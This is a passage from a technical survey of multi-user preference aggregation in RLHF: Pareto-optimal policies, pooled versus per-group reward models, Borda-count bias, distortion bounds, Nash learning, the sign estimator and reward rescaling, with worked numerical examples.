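In the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose she secretly agrees with Bob that the chance of red is only 10%. If she says so, they split the cake and she gets 20. If she claims that the chance is 40%, her weight becomes 0.8 when the cake is red, and she gets all of it. When the cake is green, her weight becomes 0.4, and she still gets half. By her true beliefs, she expects 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.

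### Disagreement about what actions do

Good policies are harder to find when users disagree about the effects of the agent's own actions than when they disagree about something the robot cannot influence, such as the colour of the cake. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions, which could be two ways to repair a machine. The first user believes that the first repair works immediately, giving a return of 1, and that the second does nothing. The second user believes that the second repair works immediately, giving a return of 4, and that the first does nothing. Each step of delay halves the return.

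A policy that tosses a coin before every attempt gives the users expected returns of about 0.67 and 2.67, each calculated from that user's own beliefs. Trying the first repair and then switching to the second gives 1 and 2, and the opposite order gives 0.5 and 4. Tossing a coin once to choose between these two plans gives 0.75 and 3, which is better for both users than tossing one before every attempt.

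To follow such a plan, the agent must remember what it has tried, because the machine looks the same after a failed repair. Critch and Russell's rule leads to the same plan. The first user was certain that the first repair would work, so when it fails, that user's weight drops to zero and the agent tries the second repair.

Grand-Clément proves that when users agree on how actions change the state, policies that consider only the current state can reach every attainable combination of returns. When users disagree about this, such policies can miss part of the Pareto frontier. If policies have memory, the attainable returns still form a convex set, so suitable weights exist for every Pareto optimal policy. But finding the best policy for given weights is NP-hard even with two users and equal weights, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

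### Users who differ in patience

Users can agree on all the facts and still discount the future differently. A user with discount factor γ multiplies a reward that arrives at step t by γᵗ, so a factor closer to 1 means more patience. For two users, the weighted sum of returns is the expected value of

Σₜ (w₁·γ₁ᵗ·r₁ₜ + w₂·γ₂ᵗ·r₂ₜ)

where r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ are their rewards at step t. Each user's reward at step t therefore has a weight proportional to wγᵗ. If the two factors are equal, the ratio between the users' weights stays at w₁ to w₂. Otherwise, the more patient user's share keeps growing. With factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and equal starting weights, the impatient user's share is

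0.9ᵗ / (0.9ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ)

This is 50% at the start, 28% by step 10, 13% by step 20 and less than 1% by step 50.

In the thermostat example, suppose the first occupant wants 70°F and has a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting weight of 0.8. The second wants 65°F and has a discount factor of 0.99 and a starting weight of 0.2. If the room changes temperature instantly, the best policy holds it at 70°F for 15 steps and at 65°F from then on. The first occupant's return is about 7.9 out of a possible 10, and the second's is about 86 out of a possible 100. Tossing a coin at the start to decide who controls the thermostat permanently would give them expected returns of 5 and 50. Both do better under the best policy because the first occupant gives up later steps in exchange for early ones. Unlike the cake bet, this trade does not require anyone to be mistaken.

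An agent that restarts from the original weights at every step can do very badly. Pitis shows this with an agent that can work or play at each step and has two equally weighted objectives. One objective gives a reward of 0.5 for play and has a discount factor of 0.5, while the other gives 0.3 for work and has a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Value at the outset |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
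| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. But on the second step the agent faces the same choice with the same weights, so it again decides to play once and start work on the next step. It therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that the users' preferences and the aggregate preference all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the aggregate satisfies Pareto indifference and gives every user some influence. He also requires dynamic consistency, which means that the agent still wants to follow its plan when the time comes. If users' discount factors can differ, no aggregate preference that depends only on the current state can meet all these conditions, so a single reward for each state and action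 is not enough.

The agent can solve the problem by multiplying each user's weight by that user's discount factor at every step. After the first step, the weights in Pitis's example are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works. The agent needs to remember only one extra number for each user, not its whole history.

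Under this rule, the users' preferences at the first step determine the policy forever, even if their wishes change. As a compromise, Pitis proposes historical discounting, in which the agent blends the accumulated weights with the users' current ones at every step. In one calculation, the users gradually come to prefer playing only once every ten steps. An agent that used only the current weights played for the first five steps, and its plan was worth 2.635 by the users' original preferences. An agent that put 98% on the accumulated weights played once, worked for 50 steps and then played every tenth step. Its plan was worth 3.198, close to the maximum of 3.200, and the agent still adapted in the end.

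Standard RLHF avoids the problem because each reply receives a single undiscounted reward. The problem can arise when an agent works for several people over a long period.

### Policies that cannot randomise

The argument for weighted sums relied on mixing policies at random, but the designers of some systems have good reason to avoid randomness. Grand-Clément notes that random choices can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance in health care.

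Suppose a system has only three responses to choose from. A is worth 10 to the first user and 0 to the second, C is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second, and a compromise is worth 4 to each. Neither A nor C dominates the compromise, since each is worse for one of the users. With weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always scores 4, while A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w). The scores of A and C add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the compromise never has the highest weighted sum.

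If the system can toss a coin between A and C, it does not need the compromise, because the coin toss gives each user 5 on average. Users who judge fairness by actual outcomes might still prefer the compromise's guaranteed 4. If the system must always give the same response, the compromise is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which can find such compromises. It multiplies each user's shortfall from their best possible return by that user's weight, then minimises the largest result. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A or C and 3 for the compromise, so the formula selects the compromise. With suitable weights, it can reach every Pareto optimal policy, deterministic or random, although some of its solutions may be only weakly Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues' learning algorithms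 work only when the policy can randomise.

A language model is a random policy, but developers can remove the randomness when they use it. Under greedy decoding, the system always picks the most likely next token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose a developer trains a model on the three responses with w = 0.51, β = 3 and a reference policy that gives each response probability 1/3. The trained model gives A 38% of the time, C 36% and the compromise 26%, so the users' average rewards are about 4.9 and 4.6. Greedy decoding does not always produce the most likely whole response, but it does here if the first token determines which response follows. The system then always answers with A and the users get 10 and 0, so a very small difference in weight decides which user gets 10.

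### Networks that are too small

A network may also be too small to represent every policy that the theory allows. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in linear networks that learn several prediction tasks at once. The tasks share one hidden layer, and each has its own output layer. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible error at the same time. With fewer units, reducing the error on one task can increase it on another, much as changing a shared policy to suit one user can make it worse for another.

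Hu and colleagues analyse networks with either one hidden unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the attainable results lie on several curved surfaces. These surfaces can meet in a valley, and the network at the bottom may be Pareto optimal and serve all the tasks about equally well. Optimising a weighted sum never yields this network, because for any weights, another network up one of the slopes scores better.

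With one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if reversing the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two tasks' predictions negatively correlated. If this is impossible, weighted sums miss part of the frontier, under some technical assumptions. For example, three tasks fail the condition if their best predictions are all negatively correlated with one another. When the predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the chance of meeting the condition falls exponentially with the number of tasks.

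Hu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden unit to predict the torques of three robot arms, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the frontier, where the network does well on only one or two tasks. The researchers also tried two versions of an algorithm that looks for changes that help all the tasks at once, and both found more balanced solutions in the middle.

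It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The proofs cover only linear networks of two particular widths, with the same inputs for every task. Hu and colleagues acknowledge experiments by Kurin and colleagues (2022) and Xin and colleagues (2022), in which well-tuned weighted sums matched or beat specialised algorithms on modern neural networks.

Choosing at random between trained networks removes the problem in theory, but the balance exists only on average, as with the coin toss between A and C. Each prediction comes from a single network, which may be poor at the task.

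## Learning each group's reward instead of one pooled reward

A developer has to learn users' rewards from people's choices before maximising a weighted sum of them. Standard RLHF learns one pooled reward, which combines people's preferences by a rule that nobody chose and can rank a response above another with a higher average reward. A developer can instead record who made each comparison and learn a separate reward for each group.

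### Pooling averages choices, not rewards

Suppose half of the people who compare responses have the first user's rewards in the running example, and the other half have the second user's. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts these choices:

| Choice | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 5% | 99.8% | 52% |
| B over C | 99.9% | 2% | 51% |
| A over C | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 50% |

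B has an average reward of 6.5, which is 1.5 more than A and C, which average 5 each. A pooled reward fitted to the last column puts B only about 0.07 ahead of A and about 0.05 ahead of C. In the earlier calculation with β = 3, training on the true average reward raised B's probability from a third to 45%. Training on the pooled reward raises it only to 34%.

The lead shrinks because fitting the pooled reward matches the average of people's choice probabilities, and a probability cannot exceed 100%. A reward difference of 3 already produces the same choice 95% of the time, so increasing it to 10 can add at most 5 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which this effect reverses the ranking of two options. For 70% of users, the first option is worth 1 more than the second, and for the other 30% it is worth M less. If M is 3 or more,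 the second option has the higher average utility. But at least 51% of all choices favour the first option, however large M is, so the pooled reward favours it too.

Aouad and colleagues also describe the bias as a set of hidden weights. If the differences between the compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward points in the direction of a weighted average of the users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is the user's chance of choosing a given response from a pair. This is 0.25 for someone who is indifferent and about 0.05 for someone who makes the same choice 95% of the time, so pooling gives less weight to people with firmer preferences. Some people may also choose more consistently without caring more, and comparisons alone can't distinguish consistency from strength of preference.

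### Pooled rewards follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if all pairs of responses appear equally often, the pooled reward ranks responses by their Borda count. Here this means a response's average chance of winning against the others. The proof uses a property of the best fit: the wins it predicts for each response match the wins in the data. If σ is the logistic function, then for every response a,

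Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other responses b. The left side grows with r(a), so a response that wins more often gets a higher reward.

The name comes from an old voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. In the running example everyone ranks B second, so B averages one point per voter regardless of group sizes. A averages more than one if the first group is a majority. The rule uses only rankings, so the result doesn't reflect that B is worth 7 out of 10 to one group and 6 out of 10 to the other.

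Bradley-Terry choices reveal a little about how strong people's preferences are, so B does slightly better than in a vote. If each group's weight is its share of the population, B maximises the weighted sum when the first group makes up between 36% and 67% of people. The pooled reward puts B first only when the first group's share is between about 48% and 53%. At 60%, the pooled reward puts A first, although B has the higher average reward (6.6, compared with 6 for A).

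The ranking also depends on which responses the developer compares. At 60%, A beats B in 57% of comparisons, but B does slightly better against C, winning 60.7% of comparisons while A wins 60.0%. If C were more than about 11 times as common in the comparisons as A and B together, the pooled reward would put B first, even with no change in people's preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average are drawn independently from the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The two rankings can differ when a response matters far more to some people than to others. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help with college applications, and most of its customers have high incomes. These customers slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant,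 an American aid programme for low-income students, while the low-income minority needs the information badly. The pooled reward is lower for responses that mention the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two rankings can differ even if, in every pair of responses, most people prefer the one with the higher average utility.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option head-to-head. This happens in the running example if the first group makes up 52.5% of people. A then narrowly beats both B and C, but the pooled reward ranks B first. B also has a higher average reward than A, so it is the better choice by that measure.

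Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport. If the first group makes up 52% of people, honest comparisons put B first. If its members always chose A over B, instead of 95% of the time, the pooled reward would put A first and they would each get 10 instead of 7.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that pooling gives each user the same expected welfare as asking a randomly chosen annotator to settle each question. This result assumes that every user's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, that the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities the pooled fit predicts, and that it faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. A group's influence therefore depends on how many of the labels it supplied.

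### When the labels are gone

Pooling can erase a conflict completely. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, two equally large camps compare three responses. A is worth 1 to one camp and 0 to the other, C is the reverse, and B is worth ½ to both. On any pair, the camps' preferences are equally strong and opposite, so each response wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons. All three therefore get the same pooled reward, and chance errors in a finite sample may lead the developer to choose A or C, which leaves one camp with nothing.

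If the developer knows which camp made each comparison, the developer can learn each camp's reward separately. B gives both camps ½ and is the best single response by the minimum or the product of their rewards. An average would not select B, because all three responses average ½. Pooling still gives the correct average here, but it removes the information that any other criterion would need.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

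Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the largest loss that heterogeneous preferences can cause. They consider a single prompt with a finite number of possible responses. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and the population can contain any mixture of such users. The developer draws users at random and asks each to compare one or more pairs. A user chooses x over y with probability

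σ(κ · (u(x) − u(y)))

Here κ is the choice sharpness. At κ = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and when κ is large people almost always choose what they prefer. The running example has κ = 10 on this scale, because dividing its rewards by 10 gives utilities between 0 and 1.

Distortion is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy. If the first group makes up 60% of people and the policy always answers A, the distortion is 6.6/6 = 1.1. The distortion of a training method is the largest distortion it produces across all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons.

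Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

once the number of possible responses is large. This factor is about 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.5 at κ = 5 and 5 at κ = 10.

The proof uses an example with one good response among many poor ones. Take κ = 5, and suppose about 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. Against any other response, the special one wins almost every comparison made by the minority and slightly less than half of those made by the majority. With these shares the two effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50:50. The data would look the same if any other response were the special one, so a method can only guess which one it is. But the special response has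 an average utility of about 0.025, about 2.5 times that of the others, which is about 0.010.

If each user makes two or more comparisons, a method might identify the special response from patterns within one person's answers. But the bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses head-to-head to every other response, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF is such a method.

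They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that does not use a reward:

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about κ when κ is large; at most the square of the unavoidable factor (6.4 at κ = 5) | Can grow exponentially with κ |
| Nash learning | Exactly the unavoidable factor (2.5 at κ = 5) | Exactly the unavoidable factor |

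The bounds for RLHF also cover direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. RLHF with a KL limit has no upper bound if the developer can favour particular pairings of responses.

An example with κ = 10 shows how a KL limit can make things so much worse. For 999 users in 1,000, response X is worth 0.1, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 1. For the remaining user, Y is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. X's average utility is about 0.1, which is 100 times Y's. But almost everyone prefers Z to both, so X and Y rarely win a comparison with Z. Y wins more often than X does because the one unusual user prefers Y to Z. If Z is 600 times as common in the comparisons as X and Y together, Y gets a higher pooled reward than X.

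This matters when the policy cannot answer with Z. If the reference policy almost never produces Z, the KL limit effectively rules it out. The trained policy then has to choose between X and Y, and it chooses Y.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. If the size of the fitted rewards is limited, then in one representative range of KL penalties the distortion is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to κ times a bound on the mismatch. That bound is the largest log ratio of a response's frequencies in the two distributions. When the distributions are the same, RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down. A developer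 can therefore avoid the worst cases by collecting comparisons between the reference policy's responses, but the distortion still grows with κ.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the better answer. Each policy's score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and training maximizes a policy's score against its strongest opponent. Adding a KL limit keeps both policies close to the reference policy. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that the solution wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy that produces one answer.

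Nash learning uses predictions of which response wins each comparison instead of a reward, so it can handle preferences that form a cycle. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. From best to worst, the first ranks the responses X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. Giving each response a single reward cannot reproduce these results. Nash learning gives each response a probability of one third.

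The Nash policy achieves the best distortion because its possible opponents include the policy with the highest average utility, and it wins at least half of its comparisons with that policy. A win rate of a half still allows a gap in average utility, because people's choices do not fully reflect the strength of their preferences, but Gölz and colleagues show that the gap cannot exceed the factor that no method can avoid. Their proof for RLHF without a KL limit has to apply the same argument twice, so the factor is squared.

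A better guarantee does not mean a better result in every case. In the running example, Nash learning without a KL limit chooses B only when the first group's share is between about 49% and 52%, an even narrower range than for the pooled reward. Outside that range, A or C beats both other responses and gets all the probability. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that preparing for the strongest opponent is more pessimistic than maximising a reward and may not suit every application. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also notes that the guarantee, which covers the whole population's average utility, does not extend to subgroups.

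### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward but change how the developer fits it. The usual loss fits the reward to match the percentage of people who prefer each response. Their sign estimator instead picks the reward whose ranking agrees with the most individual choices. If 52% of people choose B over A and 48% choose A, ranking B higher agrees with more of those choices, however large the difference in reward.

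The method assumes that individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, with deviations of the same size equally common in both directions. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Two groups of equal size satisfy this assumption whatever they want, so the sign estimator correctly ranks B first in the running example when the groups are equal. If the first group makes up 60% of people, the assumption fails and the method ranks A first. The method doesn't protect a minority with much stronger preferences than the majority, which is the case that causes most concern.

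Even with symmetry, the sign estimator recovers only the order of responses by average utility. When utility is a weighted sum of features, it recovers only the relative sizes of the average weights. Its error falls with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact best fit is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

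The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated each persona's chance of preferring one response over another for 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each persona's answers and treated the average of these functions as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true averages from 63° with the usual loss to 41°, and the share of pairs on which they disagreed from about 13% to less than 8%, even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. The method also beat an algorithm that sorted the personas into two, three or five groups by expectation-maximisation, although that algorithm used a record of who made each choice.

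### Learning separate rewards

A developer who knows which group made each comparison can fit one Bradley-Terry model per group. The first user's choices then show that A is worth 3 more than B and B is worth 7 more than C, and the second user's choices don't affect this estimate. But each model is fit to only a fraction of the data.

Zhong and colleagues reduce the number of values to estimate by assuming that the groups' rewards have a common structure. They represent a prompt and response by d features, which could come from the last layer of a language model. A group's reward is a weighted sum of these features. With 1,000 features and 100 groups, fitting each group separately would mean estimating 100,000 numbers. Zhong and colleagues instead use a low-rank model, which assumes that groups differ only along a small number, r, of shared directions, such as length or formality. If r is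 2, the developer needs 2,000 numbers to describe the directions and 2 for each group, or 2,200 in total. Every group's comparisons help to find the directions, but each group keeps its own two numbers.

With n comparisons from each of M groups, the error in each group's estimated reward is at most proportional to

√( (r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n )

with probability 1 − δ. The error for one group on its own would be about √(d/n). In the example with 1,000 features, leaving out the logarithms, the joint method replaces 1,000 under the square root with 4 + 40 = 44. The result requires that the groups differ enough to reveal every shared direction, and that the compared responses vary in all their features.

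The last step is to choose a policy while accounting for the remaining uncertainty about the rewards. For each group, Zhong and colleagues calculate the set of rewards consistent with the data. They score every policy by the lowest welfare it could have under any rewards in these sets, and choose the policy with the highest score. Suppose the data show that B's average reward is between 6 and 7, and a rarely compared response's is between 4.5 and 9.5. The second response has the higher midpoint, 7 rather than 6.5, but the method chooses B because its lowest possible value is higher. Welfare can be the average of the groups' returns, their product or their minimum, so the developer has to decide explicitly how to combine them.

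The gap in welfare between the learned policy and the best policy shrinks at the same rate as the error in the rewards, provided the comparisons cover the kinds of responses the best policy would give. The guarantees for these reward-based methods apply only to deterministic policies. They also assume that the developer knows which group each person belongs to and that people answer honestly. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under such procedures. When preferences form cycles, they replace the rewards with a table of each group's choices and look for a policy that no other policy beats, as in Nash learning.

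*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about users improves the results of direct alignment methods like DPO. With feedback from every type of user, a direct method can learn the best policy for the average reward, but any direct method guaranteed to find that policy uses data inefficiently.

### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Without group labels, a developer who gets only one comparison from each person can't tell weak preferences from strong disagreement. If everyone is indifferent between two responses, half will choose each. The same happens if half strongly prefer one response and half the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

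Asking people twice would separate the two cases. Indifferent people would repeat their choice about half the time, while people with strong preferences would almost always repeat it. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repetitions a developer needs to rank language models by average utility. If p is a person's chance of preferring one model's answer, the difference in utility times κ is

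log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

With d repetitions, the developer can estimate the first d terms of this sum without bias. For the first user's choice between A and B, where the true difference is 3, the estimate averages 0.9 with one comparison, 2.0 with five and 2.8 with twenty. The missing terms shrink exponentially, so the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in general. A simpler method, which fits each person's utilities within their allowed range and averages them, needs repetitions that grow in number with 1/Δ².

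Most people do not need to answer that many times. Aiyer and Shao's most efficient algorithm randomly chooses how many repetitions to request from each person. It rarely requests many, and when it does, it gives the later terms extra weight. The average number of repetitions per person then stays constant however small Δ is.

Existing data fall well short of this. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Repeating a comparison may also work less well with real people, because the theory assumes that each choice is independent, but someone who sees the same pair again may remember their earlier choice.

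### Evidence from simulated and real annotators

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled and separate rewards in a small simulation. The 60 programmed raters formed three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Each group followed its preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts, and the researchers tested the rewards on raters held out from training.

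| Group | Accuracy of the pooled reward | Accuracy of separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The researchers did not train a policy, so the experiment measures only how well each reward predicts choices. They also inferred the groups by clustering, and the clusters matched the true groups only moderately, so the experiment does not show what would happen with recorded identities.

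Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that pooling lets majorities dominate, but their simulation cannot show this because the three groups they describe are equal in size, including Group 1, which they call the majority. The pooled reward's overall accuracy is also below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests it was an unusually weak baseline.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some human annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. A reward trained only on the helpfulness comparisons matched 72.6% of new helpfulness judgements, while a reward trained on both sets matched 68.2%. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the pooled reward scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a reward trained only on harmlessness. This is direct evidence that pooling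 loses information, but the conflict came from the annotators' instructions rather than from differences in their values.

The same experiment suggests how to detect a conflict when nobody has recorded its source. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data.

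Wojtowicz and colleagues studied 2,387 real annotators from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences between language model responses. They fitted a separate reward to each annotator's choices and calculated how each person would fare under several ways of combining the rewards. Both pooled RLHF and the policy that maximised the sum of the fitted rewards left some people worse off than choosing between the responses at random. Learning separate rewards therefore does not protect everyone by itself, but it let the researchers calculate policies that kept every annotator's welfare above a chosen floor.

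### Whom to ask next

Human comparisons are expensive, so a developer may use a language model to predict most of the answers and collect the rest from people. If the predictions are less accurate for some people, the data will represent them poorly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which questions to ask which people.

They score how well the data represent each person, with 1 for perfect labels and lower values for larger prediction errors. The value of asking person i another question is then roughly

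expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (Uᵢ + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Here Uᵢ is the person's current score and wᵢ is a priority that the developer chooses. With ρ = 1, a given improvement counts the same at any score. Lower values of ρ favour people with low scores. At ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.85. The method estimates the errors by comparing the model's predictions with those of three other language models, then repeatedly selects the most valuable question.

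Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of simulated personas, obtaining the correct labels for 20% of the comparisons. When they doubled the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas with ρ = 1, that group received more than a third of the questions. Its average score rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while scores fell for the population as a whole and for the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced the favoured group's gain and raised the worst-represented tenth's score by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

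Ding and colleagues then trained policies that see a description of the persona, so the policies are conditioned rather than shared. With the doubled priority and ρ = −5, labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average accuracy gap between policies trained only on predicted labels and policies trained only on correct ones. The choice of priorities affected the trained policies much less than it had affected the data. In the two collections where they varied the priorities, each measure of accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points across four settings, while the method's advantage over asking for labels at random was at least 0.37 points.

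Thirteen human raters also ranked the answers of four policies by how well they suited a given persona. The policy trained with the selected questions had an average rank of 2.30, compared with 2.75 for questions chosen at random and 2.31 for a policy trained on all the correct labels. The raters judged on behalf of simulated people, so we don't yet know whether the method helps real users whose preferences a model predicts badly.

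## Putting different users' rewards on a common scale

A developer who has learned a separate reward for each user might add the rewards with equal weights, which selects B in the running example. If the second user's learned rewards had been 0, 12 and 20 instead of 0, 6 and 10, that user would still rank the responses in the same order and place B 60% of the way from A to C, but the sums would change.

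| Response | Original sum | Sum with the second user's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 19 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

The best response is now C, because doubling the second user's rewards has the same effect as lowering the first user's weight from 1/2 to 1/3, and C beats B when that weight is below 4/11. So equal weights have no definite meaning until the developer fixes the size of a unit of reward for each user.

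### Consistent choosers gain weight

Adding a constant to a user's utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it describes. Of the two, only multiplying changes how much the user counts in a weighted sum.

The Bradley-Terry model may seem to supply a natural unit, since a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response. But this unit measures consistency. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. A person has a utility for each response, random noise of scale τ disturbs each utility, and the person picks whichever response then looks better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing y over z is

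σ((u(y) − u(z)) / τ)

The choice sharpness κ is 1/τ, so the learned reward is κ times the utility, plus a constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats the same multiplier as the annotator's ability, where zero means the labels are random. It finds that more able annotators and more varied responses both improve the labels, and that these two effects are always coupled, which is why comparisons can't separate consistency from strength of preference.

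Suppose the utilities in the running example are already in comparable units, but the second user chooses twice as sharply as the first. The second user's learned rewards are then 0, 12 and 20, and the developer picks C although B has the higher average utility. The developer picks B only if the second user's sharpness is between 0.5 and 1.75 times the first user's. Fitting separate rewards and adding them therefore gives decisive people more influence, whereas fitting one pooled reward gave them less.

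A very small change in behaviour can produce such a gain. The second user's reward for C is 4 higher than for B, so they choose C 98.2% of the time. If they chose it 99.97% of the time, the learned difference would double to 8. If a user always chooses C, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so that user's weight is determined by the limit the developer puts on the size of rewards.

How consistently annotators answer can also be related to what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Giving inconsistent annotators less weight is therefore not a neutral way to clean the data.

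### Four ways to rescale

The simplest remedies apply a formula to each user's rewards before adding them. In the table below, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a user's reward under the reference policy, which assigns probability 1/3 to each of A, B and C. J is the user's expected return from a policy, and J* is the highest expected return any policy could give that user.

| Method | Formula | Scores of A, B and C | Best after doubling the second user's rewards |
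|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | (r − min) / (max − min) | 1, 1.3, 1 | B |
| Equal variance | (r − m) / s | −0.26, 0.48, −0.22 | B |
| Gain over the reference policy | r − m | −1, 2, −1 | C |
| Share of own best attainable gain | (J − m) / (J* − m) | −0.14, 0.45, −0.31 | B |

Equal range rescales each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1, so one extreme response can change which response the developer picks, even if nobody would choose the extreme one. Suppose a response D is worth −90 to the first user and 0 to the second. The first user's values for A, B and C become 1, 0.97 and 0.9, all in the top tenth of the scale. The sums are 1, 1.57 and 1.9, so the developer picks C instead of B.

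Rescaling each user's rewards to equal variance is less sensitive to a single extreme, but the scale depends on how often each response occurs. Suppose the reference policy gives 100 responses the same probability. The first user values one response at 10 and the second values half of them at 10, and both value the rest at 0. Their standard deviations are about 1 and 5, so the same gap of 10 becomes about 10 for the first user and 2 for the second after rescaling.

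Subtracting each user's return under the reference policy sets a zero point but not a unit, so it doesn't correct for one user's rewards being multiplied by a constant. It does show which users would be better off under the reference policy. In the example, B is the only response that gives both users more than the reference policy does. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly measure each person's welfare as the gain over choosing between two responses at random.

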